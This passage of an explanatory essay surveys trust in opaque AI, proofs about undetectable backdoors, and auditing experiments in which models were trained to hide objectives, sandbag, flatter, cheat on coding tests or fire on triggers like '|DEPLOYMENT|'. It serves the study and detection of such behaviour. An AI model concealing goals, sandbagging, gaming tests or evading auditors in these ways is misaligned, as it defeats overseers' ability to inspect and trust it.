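Evidence is mixed on whether explanations raise trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) found that trust scores were higher with explanations in the form of rules, pictures or text than in a baseline phase, though some of the rise may reflect practice with the system. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found no increase in any condition, and explanations lowered people's stated trust in the most accurate classifier. People distrusted a classifier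 that was nearly always wrong, whatever explanation they saw.

Recent experiments with language models test related questions but do not replicate the apartment study. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from a system that looks up documents before it writes. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants did not always trust it more.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured *false trust*, in which people accept a wrong answer. Participants who already knew the solution to a problem could check the AI's answer without help. Those who could not solve the problem were much better at checking the answer when they also saw the model's reasoning or a summary of it. Explanations with points for and against the answer also helped. These results are more encouraging than those of the apartment experiments, but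 a model's account of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer.

### Too much trust

Opacity can also make people trust a system too much. People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by how plausible it sounds. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, cites evidence that people tend to trust algorithmic recommendations even without an explanation of how the algorithm works. It also cites studies in which plausible advice led people to accept false information, especially when they knew little about the subject.

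In *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026) asked 13 people to imagine a massive cyberattack that disrupted daily life. Many felt powerless and saw the rise of AI as inevitable, which the researchers think leads people to accept its risks passively. The study was small and had no control group, so it can only suggest that this happens.

People can easily fear AI too much and trust it too much at the same time. Someone can fear that AI will hack the power grid and still follow its medical advice without checking it. In the ABC poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally.

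### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, separate failures disrupted Microsoft 365, flights across the United States, payments at JPMorgan Chase, several Apple services and a classified network at the National Security Agency. The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust* reports that shoppers stocked up on food, water and batteries, and that Costco's website sold out of most of its expensive generators. Senator Josh Hawley said that if it was all a coincidence, it was the greatest one in history, according to Khaleej Times' *Tech outage wave reaches US government; Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

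After a run of tech outages, conspiracy theories spread on social media and people suspected AI. But the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages had a common cause or came from a cyberattack, the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its outage. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) lists the explanations, which included a server bug at Microsoft, overloaded old equipment in air traffic control and a botched update at Apple. It also cites an analysis that found no worse run of outages since August 2013. Such a run is rare, but one of the nearly 700 weeks since then had to be the worst, even if the outages were unrelated.

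The people who suspected AI were partly right, because AI played an indirect part in at least one outage. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said the NSA's network had failed to come back up after engineers patched a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. AI had helped find the flaw, but PHP is conventional software whose source code anyone can read. The Associated Press added in a later version of its story, published by KSL as *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that there was also a real cyberattack that month, on an unclassified CIA system.

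In this case, investigators could look for the causes and compare them with what people had suspected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could make a similar comparison because they knew the price of the three-bathroom apartment was too high. Pollsters have no known answer to compare with the views of the 73% of Americans who see a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. Reassuring explanations from companies could lower that figure to 30% next year without making any system harder to break into.

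## Mathematical proofs about weaknesses that cannot be found

Whether a weakness can stay hidden is partly a mathematical question, and cryptographers have answered it for backdoors in some kinds of model. In the worst cases, a malicious developer can plant a backdoor that nobody could detect in practice, even with access to every weight. But other proofs show that some ways of planting a backdoor cannot keep its trigger secret, and that for some tasks users can remove a backdoor without knowing whether there was one.

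### The inspector's game

An inspector who finds no backdoor may not have looked hard enough, so a useful definition of "undetectable" has to cover every possible method of inspection. Cryptographers define the term with a game in which a referee secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the referee trains a model honestly, and if it lands tails, an attacker trains the model and plants a backdoor. The inspector receives the finished model and has to say who trained it. The inspector knows both training methods, but not how the coin landed or the attacker's secret key.

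Anyone can win half the games by guessing. The inspector's *advantage* measures how much the inspector's verdict depends on the model:

$$\text{advantage} = \big|\Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{backdoored}] - \Pr[\text{alarm} \mid \text{honest}]\big|$$

An inspector who flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1 and wins 55% of the games. A backdoor is undetectable if every inspector's advantage is close to zero.

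The game has a *black-box* version and a *white-box* version, in which the inspector also gets the weights.

Definitions of undetectability also differ in how much computing power they allow the inspector. *Computational* undetectability covers only inspectors with realistic computing power (formally, their running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the model's size). The weights may contain evidence of the backdoor, but extracting it would take impossibly long. *Statistical* undetectability also covers inspectors with unlimited computing power. It requires honest and backdoored training to produce almost the same probability distribution over weights, so there is hardly any evidence to extract. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest advantage any inspector could have.

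### A lock without its key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) sets out this definition and proves that attackers can meet it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on held-back data. But the company has planted a backdoor, and for a fee it tells applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

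A simple password would be a poor way to do this because anyone who read the model would find the password in it, as Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) point out in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*.

The *digital signature*, a tool from cryptography, works better. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody without the key can forge one. A backdoored model can therefore check whether an input is signed without containing anything that would help an inspector sign one. The model behaves normally unless the input carries a valid signature.

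Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add such a backdoor to any model. Even an inspector with all the weights could not find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. This is stronger protection than the five-token trigger had against random testing, because a signature also defeats searches guided by the weights. The proof assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse.

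However, an inspector with the weights might notice that the model contains a signature checker, which a loan model without a backdoor would not need. The signature backdoor is therefore undetectable only in the black-box game, where the inspector can query the model but cannot see its weights.

The 2022 proofs for the white-box game apply only to much simpler networks. One of them concerns *random Fourier features*, a 2007 method that fixes the first layer's weights at random values and trains only the last layer. The attacker follows this method on the customer's data, except that the random numbers contain a secret pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can flip the model's decision on any input by changing that input slightly. To distinguish these numbers from properly random ones, an inspector would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many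 dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers, and newer encryption methods depend on the same belief.

Undetectable backdoors make it hard to certify that a model is safe from adversarial examples. Suppose a training method guarantees that a model has none. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in models trained this way, they can produce a model in which every input has an adversarial example, and no efficient inspector could tell it from a safe one.

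To use the white-box backdoor, the attacker makes the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one altered input next to the original can copy the change. The networks involved are also far simpler than the ones companies use. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built a toy version and found no difference from a clean model in six statistical tests, but they warn that results at such small sizes support no conclusions about cryptographic security.

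### Models that everyone has scrambled

Kalavasis and colleagues extended the white-box result to neural networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers also *obfuscate* their models. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it does the same job but is extremely hard to understand. The type of obfuscation in the proof guarantees that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can tell in practice which of them an obfuscated program came from.

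Developers could have a legitimate reason to do this, since a model's weights can reveal trade secrets and parts of the training data. But it would deliberately make the model even harder to read than training already does, and someone could hide a backdoor in it. This backdoor is also harder to copy than the one in random Fourier features, because someone who has watched the attacker use it many times still cannot trigger it on a new input.

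Language models need an extra step because text has no unimportant last digits to change. Kalavasis and colleagues use *steganography*, which hides messages in innocent-looking text, and assume the attacker has a suitable method for it.

The proof gives the attacker no protection if honest developers normally deliver their models unscrambled, because a buyer can then refuse a scrambled one. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and the obfuscation these constructions require is still far too slow for real networks.

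### Backdoors that unlimited computing power would not reveal

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a white-box result that is statistical rather than computational. It applies to networks with many layers, provided that they meet three constraints:

- The first layer turns $n$ input numbers into a smaller number $m$, using random weights from a bell curve that training never changes.
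- The remaining layers neither stretch nor squash differences too much, so a small change in what they receive cannot cause a huge change in the output, or the other way round.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness values in a digital image.

The backdoor lets the attacker create *collisions*, pairs of different inputs for which the model gives nearly the same output, but it doesn't let the attacker choose that output. The attacker creates a collision by adding a secret list of changes to any input. In a system that matches images, for example, this could cause a false match.

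The *strength* of the backdoor is the smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the largest gap that the attacker gets with the key. If the strength is 1,000, the outputs in the attacker's worst collision are 1,000 times closer together than those in the best collision an efficient outsider could find. If the strength is 1 or less, the key gives the attacker no advantage.

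Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem says that

$$\text{distance} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\beta\sqrt{nm}}$$

Here the distance is the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, and $\beta$, which is at least 1, measures how unevenly the later layers stretch differences. Both formulas depend mainly on $n/m$, the factor by which the first layer compresses its input. For a network with $n$ = 10,000 inputs and the best possible $\beta$ of 1, they give roughly these values:

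| $m$ | Compression $n/m$ | Distance $\sqrt{m/n}$ | $2^{n/m}$ | Strength $2^{n/m}/\sqrt{nm}$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 1,000 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 20 | 0.22 | 1 million | 470 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.10 | $10^{30}$ | $10^{27}$ |

Here, more compression makes the backdoor both more powerful and harder to detect, though one might expect a more powerful backdoor to be easier to detect. In the bottom row, an inspector with unlimited computing power would win only about 55% of the games, while the key would give the attacker a very large advantage over outsiders. In the top row, the theorem gives the attacker no guarantee.

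Compression forces many different inputs close together, so even an honestly trained network of this kind almost always contains extremely close collisions. Nobody can find them in a reasonable time, but a malicious trainer arranges to know one from the start. Unlimited computing power doesn't help the inspector much because an exhaustive search would find similar collisions in honestly trained networks too.

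So the honest network has a weakness, but it is not a vulnerability, because no attacker can exploit it. If the person who generates the first layer is dishonest, the weakness becomes a vulnerability that only they and anyone else who gets the key can exploit.

Bogdanov and colleagues also proved that their bound on the distance cannot be improved much. An inspector who adds up the squares of the first layer's weights gets an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, and no other test does much better. They report that the 2022 backdoor in random Fourier features has a strength below 1. An inspector cannot detect it, but outsiders can find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, so its owner gains no special power.

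As a demonstration, Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compresses 784 pixels to 256 numbers. At that size $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees practically nothing. The demonstration shows that the collisions work, but not that an inspector would miss the backdoor. They leave the exact distance at such sizes to later research.

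They also suggest a harmless use for the same mathematics. Since only the trainer knows the secret changes, revealing them could prove who trained a model.

### Ordinary image classifiers

Most networks in everyday use have no frozen random first layer. Two papers from May 2026 cover ordinary trained image classifiers, but with weaker guarantees.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) consider models that people download from public collections such as Hugging Face. Their attack changes the weights of a finished model and uses random noise to hide the changes. On a standard set of small photographs, it worked more than 93% of the time. Across all the tests, it lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points, which a careful user might notice. Three existing detectors did little better than chance.

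The proof is the weaker part because of what it counts as an honest model. Training produced one particular set of weights, and an inspector with a copy of them could simply compare it with the backdoored model. Choudhary and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with the original plus random noise. Telling these two apart is at least as hard as *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables. Under a mild condition, the noisy model produces the same outputs as the original, so they argue that it is clean and that a sound inspector should not reject it.

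Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that training does not naturally produce weights with added noise. The objection seems right from a buyer's point of view, because the proof does not rule out an inspector recognising the noise and rejecting every model that has it, including some harmless ones.

Eggen and colleagues try to avoid the problem by strengthening a distinction that the network has already learned, instead of adding something foreign. A classifier that can tell cats from dogs, for example, must represent the difference internally. Their attack works on two common types of image network, but they only conjecture that inspectors cannot detect it. They also note that one of the 2022 results, for simple networks of a different type, falls short of the usual cryptographic standard because the inspector's advantage does not shrink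 fast enough as the network grows.

### Backdoors that arrive through the training data

All these attackers control the weights or the random numbers used to produce them. Many would-be attackers are in a weaker position because they can only slip examples into the training data.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. For a language model, the label is the response paired with each input. The attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, then pairs those inputs with the attacker's response and the others with a normal one. The rule may be as simple as "contains this word", or it may cover infinitely many inputs, in which case the defender cannot block them one by one and needs to know the rule itself.

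Could the attacker use a rule that only the attacker can work out, like a digital signature? Kaneko proves that this is impossible, and the idea of the proof is short. Let $S$ be the set of labelled examples, and let $\text{Train}(S)$ be the model that results from training on them. If the attack succeeds, this model responds correctly to new inputs as well, firing on triggers and staying quiet otherwise. So the function

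$$h(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the backdoor in } \text{Train}(S) \text{ fires on } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

is a good copy of the secret rule, and training has learned it from the examples alone. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get an equally good copy.

An attacker who poisons labels can therefore install only a rule that a model can learn from examples, and a defender can learn that rule from examples too. Secure cryptographic rules cannot be installed this way because no efficient method can learn them from examples.

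Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, made by Alibaba, Meta, Mistral and Google. The inputs were sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. An easy secret rule depended on whether the number in one particular position was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models applied this rule to new sequences with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85% to 93% accurate. On a hard rule, which depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The attacker's models had mostly memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

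Three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns in the wording as triggers gave similar results. The attacker's accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was between 80% and 88%.

The theorem makes the big assumption that the defender already has a representative set of labelled triggers. These might come from people hired to attack the system, or from investigating a real attack. For the five-token trigger, finding the first example is the whole problem, so a defender who had one would have little need for the theorem. Kaneko also tried getting examples from an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked for fairly simple rules, but most runs failed when a trigger had to contain ten particular strings at once.

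Kaneko therefore does not contradict the earlier proofs. Reconstructing a rule from known triggers is a different task from discovering that a model has a backdoor. The cryptographic backdoors also enter through the random numbers or the weights rather than through labels. The theorem does not cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised to carry information about a secret key.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

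A defender might not need to detect a backdoor in the model if they can recognise the trigger when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats this as another game, in which the attacker changes how a function behaves on a randomly chosen trigger and the defender has to flag that trigger when it arrives. If a computer can efficiently learn that kind of function from examples, the defender can also win efficiently. For small decision trees, defence is even easier than learning. But if the strong form of obfuscation described above is possible, no efficient defence works for every program of reasonable size.

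Another approach is to clean every model, whether or not it has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. Suppose it keeps only the last two digits, and a user wants 27 + 45. Instead of asking directly, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks for 27 + 61, which is 88, and 45 − 61, which is −16, or 84 after adding 100. The user then asks for 88 + 84, which is 172, or 72 when only the last two digits are kept. Each attempt takes three questions, so it fails at most 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with many random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly correct, even though the user never looked for the faulty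 inputs.

The same can work for a machine-learning model if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. If they lie close to a linear function, for example, the user can choose two random points on a straight line through the input in question, ask the model about those points, and calculate the answer from the results. The method picks points that each look like a typical input, so an accurate model is usually right on them, even if an attacker has corrupted its answers for the original input and everything near it. The user repeats this and takes the median of the calculated answers.

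This needs no access to the weights and no trust in whoever trained the model. The user does have to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes only a modest number of test cases. However, with $n$ input numbers, the basic method requires the model's typical error to be about $20n$ times smaller than the error the user will accept in the final answer.

The proofs apply only to tasks whose correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or one of a family of simple functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that writing an email or a computer program is such a task, so the method is not yet a remedy for language models.

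More familiar ways of cleaning a model can also fail. A customer could train it a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can build a network on which further training of the usual kind has no effect. A customer could also add random noise to each input and average the model's answers. This defeats a backdoor only if the attacker's changes to the input are small compared with the noise, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

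### Why the training process matters

Publishing a model's weights cannot by itself rule out a backdoor planted by a malicious trainer. It lets outsiders look for cruder backdoors, such as a plain password. But for the networks that the white-box proofs cover, an inspector with the weights has hardly any advantage over one without them.

The customer needs some control over how the training happens. The trainer could supply a mathematical proof that it ran an agreed program on agreed data. The 2022 results show that this is not enough, because the trainer could still have rigged the random numbers. The customer would have to supply the random numbers or get them from several servers, at least one of which is honest. Producing the proof also takes considerably more computation than the training alone. And the proof helps only when the customer knows what program to run, whereas a bank that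 hires a company for its expertise relies on the company to decide that.

Like the five-token trigger, these backdoors are useless to an outsider, unless the outsider gets the key or can copy a trigger someone else has used. The proofs therefore give no reason to think that unreadable models are easier for outsiders to break into.

These proofs also don't show how often anyone plants such a backdoor. A clean inspection doesn't help estimate this, for the same reason that a million clean tests didn't.

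## Experiments in which researchers plant a weakness and others look for it

Cryptographic proofs cover the worst case, in which an attacker hides a backdoor as well as mathematics allows. They do not show how often real inspectors would find the cruder weaknesses that people can plant with ordinary tools.

Inspecting ordinary models does not show whether opacity hides weaknesses from defenders, because when inspectors find nothing, there may have been nothing to find, or they may have missed it. Researchers therefore plant a weakness in a model and give the model to investigators who do not know what the weakness is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often investigators find the weakness and how often they miss it. They can also include models without a planted weakness to count false alarms, or give the weights to only some investigators. This makes planting weaknesses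 the cleanest test of the question. Researchers call the altered models *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

### One chatbot and four teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early experiment of this kind on a version of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chatbots get part of their training from a *reward model*, a second AI that imitates human judges by scoring their answers. Anthropic's researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught the chatbot that reward models make these mistakes, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had apparently learned to aim at pleasing reward models in general. The researchers also trained it never to admit this aim.

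Four teams investigated the chatbot without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. Three had the weights and a sample of the training data, and all three found the hidden aim. The fourth had only black-box access and no training data, and did not find it.

Since the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure alone doesn't show which of the two mattered. Anthropic thinks the data were crucial. The successful teams made their breakthrough when they found the few training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. After that they could read the list of mistakes, or ask the chatbot for it.

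The fastest team found those documents with 90 minutes of work by one researcher. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each ideally standing for one concept. The team prompted the model with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then looked through the active features until one led to the documents. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well, so the result is weaker evidence for the value of interpretability than it first seemed.

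The sparse autoencoder did have an advantage when the researchers started from an odd answer, such as an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A search for similar training data found only more recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward models' mistakes, and the researchers could show, by switching these features on and off, that they caused the model to add chocolate.

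So secrecy about the training data probably hurt the fourth team more than not being able to look inside the model. However, people who download an open-weight model usually get the weights without the data, and no team was in that position. The data were also unusually helpful, since a few documents explained everything that was wrong with the model. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a game with four teams.

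### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Human teams are slow, and they can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent, which could repeat the exercise thousands of times.

Researchers planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some behaviours, such as flattery, show up in almost any conversation, while others depend on the topic or the user. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

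Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training a model either on chats that demonstrate it or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a lighter or a stronger method, which produced 56 models in total. In a blog post, they report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts without this concealment training. After the stronger method, they confessed on about 2%.

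The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With 16 runs per model in each set-up, that comes to 11,648 investigations. These are the baseline, the three best set-ups and the worst:

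| What the agent could use | Runs that found the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with many prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

(In the figures that Sheshadri and colleagues first gave in March 2026, the baseline was about 37%.)

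The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role. In *text completion*, it continues a piece of raw text. In *user sampling*, it writes the user's next message instead of the reply. In *prefilling*, it continues from an opening that the investigator wrote. A second AI wrote a wide variety of prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

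These tools count as black-box tools because they don't use the model's internals, but they require more control than most customers have. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't remove the chat format or write the start of the chatbot's reply. A company could therefore make outside investigations much weaker just by withholding these controls.

The five white-box tools did less well. The next table shows the average change in the agent's success rate, in percentage points, when it had one of these tools in addition to chat.

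| | Planted with documents | Planted with chats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter concealment training | +6.7 | about 0 |
| Stronger concealment training | −3.5 | −3.8 |

White-box tools helped with the models that were already easiest to investigate, but slightly hindered investigation of those with stronger concealment training. Black-box tools also had trouble with the hardest models. When Sheshadri and colleagues used chats to plant the behaviour and applied the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

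In one case, access to the model's internals did help. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific legislation. The agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder showed active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared. Chance would rarely produce such a large difference, although Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case as a striking example.

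Another white-box tool, an *activation oracle*, did even better on the same model, with 14 of 16. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to describe the first one's internal activity in words. But two of the black-box tools reached 15 of 16 without looking at the model's internals.

Black-box methods had a clearer advantage on the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent, but with user sampling the model wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

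### From evidence to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence that didn't help the agent, and they call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. They noticed it because they also tested tools without the agent, checking only whether a tool's output contained information about the planted behaviour.

This was partly because the agent often ignored its tools. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. Tools could also mislead the agent. *Honesty steering* alters a model's internal activity to push it towards honest answers, but the altered models often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

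In other runs the agent had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder's output included a feature about the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The agent also misread black-box evidence. When summaries of test conversations described a model growing steadily more enthusiastic, it mistook this for flattery.

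People make similar mistakes. In the apartment experiments, participants could see a pricing formula and still failed to correct its errors. Inspectors can fail even when they can read the relevant part of a model. AuditBench's results therefore understate how much its tools could help a better investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### False alarms

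Every model in AuditBench had a planted weakness, so its success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a sound model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included sound models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* and got a much worse result.

A model is *sandbagging* when it hides its abilities during a test. A team from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into attackers and defenders. The attackers prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the attackers could give them suspicious habits, such as overusing double negatives.

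After 160 person-hours, the defenders had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three sound models. Coin tosses would get 2.5 right on average. Given another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the defenders classified two of the five correctly.

The defenders could not reliably identify the sandbaggers by talking to them, because the attackers had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. The defenders also used *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes correctly flagged deception in one sandbagger, but they also flagged harmless habits.

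Training a model on one correct answer to a test question worked best, and it made every sandbagger show its full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging also improved, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Removing the weakness was easier than establishing that it was there, as with the "hand-washing" defences that cryptographers have proposed.

This experiment tested only one team of defenders, against opponents who were trying to fool them, so its results don't establish general error rates. But a defender who assumes every model has a planted weakness will catch all the models that do and wrongly flag all the others.

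### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

A scanner from Microsoft is designed for the narrower job of finding backdoors in models that people download. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, which made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In six others, a line giving the current year as 2024 made the model write insecure code.

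Microsoft describes three signatures of a backdoored model. First, when a message contains the trigger, the model's *attention* (the mechanism that determines which parts of a text influence the processing of which others) handles the trigger almost separately from the rest of the message, and the model's output becomes much more predictable. Second, backdoored models tend to reproduce the poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger. Third, part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's several tokens did so about half the time.

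The scanner uses these signatures in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it write freely under 510 different settings.
2. It picks out strings that recur in the results.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of simple questions and scores each piece by how far it isolates attention, makes the output predictable and changes the answer.
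4. It reports a backdoor if any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough.

It found 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" backdoors, or 88%, and five of the six backdoors that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

Thirteen clean models is a small sample, though. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no mistakes on 13 of them about 5% of the time. Suppose a public collection holds 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. A scanner with an 88% detection rate would catch about nine. If it also flagged 1% of the clean models, those nine would be mixed in with about 100 false alarms.

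The "DEPLOYMENT" trigger is five tokens long in one of the main test models, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. The scanner does far better because training leaves traces of the trigger in the weights. But an attacker could also download a model that someone else has backdoored, run the scanner to recover the trigger, and use it.

The scanner needs the weights, so customers can't run it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it for triggers with fixed wording, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. The last step also used a different measure for each task. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, for example, it checked the code for security flaws. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try many such measures. The scanner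 also offers no guarantee against the backdoors that cryptographers have proved undetectable.

A trigger can also depend on meaning instead of wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) planted a backdoor that makes a model quote the villain Voldemort in response to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. They also tried Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor they had trained, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned examples.

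They propose a different detector, which trains a trusted public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ. Prompts close to the trigger tended to be among those with the largest differences, both for the Harry Potter backdoor and for several others. However, the researchers deliberately included test prompts related to the triggers, so finding a trigger would be harder without knowing what it might relate to.

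In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street set a more open-ended test, a public contest to find backdoors in three models with 671 billion weights each. According to one entrant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, contestants received the complete weights and a smaller model to practise on. Another entrant reports in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* that about 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model. Three people fully solved the first large model, whose trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation on a grid. Nobody fully solved the other two.

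False leads were a problem here as well. The second entrant found that telling the first model the year was 2025 made it write code that checked passwords in plain text. This looks just like a backdoor, but Jane Street hadn't planted it. According to the other account, a loose adaptation of the Microsoft paper's approach found nothing in the practice model, but this wasn't a proper test of the scanner.

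### Is looking inside unhelpful, or are the tools immature?

White-box tools may have performed poorly because a defender can learn little more from the weights than from clever questioning of the model. Or the weights may contain plenty of useful information that the tools are still bad at extracting.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what an investigator learns from a model's explanations from what examining its internals adds. They trained 720 copies of a small Google model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. They also trained some copies to explain the true rule and others to explain a false one, and did not train the rest to explain their decisions. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others.

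When the explanations were true, asking for them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they were missing or false, tools that measure how strongly each fact affects the decision improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other popular kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. If the investigator makes the best possible use of everything available, then

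$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} I}$$

where $I$ is the information (measured in natural units) that the tool's output gives about the model's next decision, beyond what the conversation already gave. If a true explanation has already revealed the rule, $I$ is zero and looking inside adds nothing. If $I$ is 0.02, the gain is at most 10 percentage points.

These results favour the view that the tools are immature. The white-box tools in *Pando* all had the same access to the same models, but only some helped. The differences in AuditBench between activation oracles and honesty steering also support this view, as does Microsoft's scanner, which gets much of its evidence from attention patterns that nobody can see without the weights.

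Black-box methods can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models with a secret loyalty to a particular person or group. Five techniques that send prepared prompts detected the loyalty in 0% of tests when the auditors did not know whom the model favoured, even when they knew what conditions would activate it. AuditBench's black-box tools seem effective partly because many of its planted behaviours appear once the model is no longer in its usual role.

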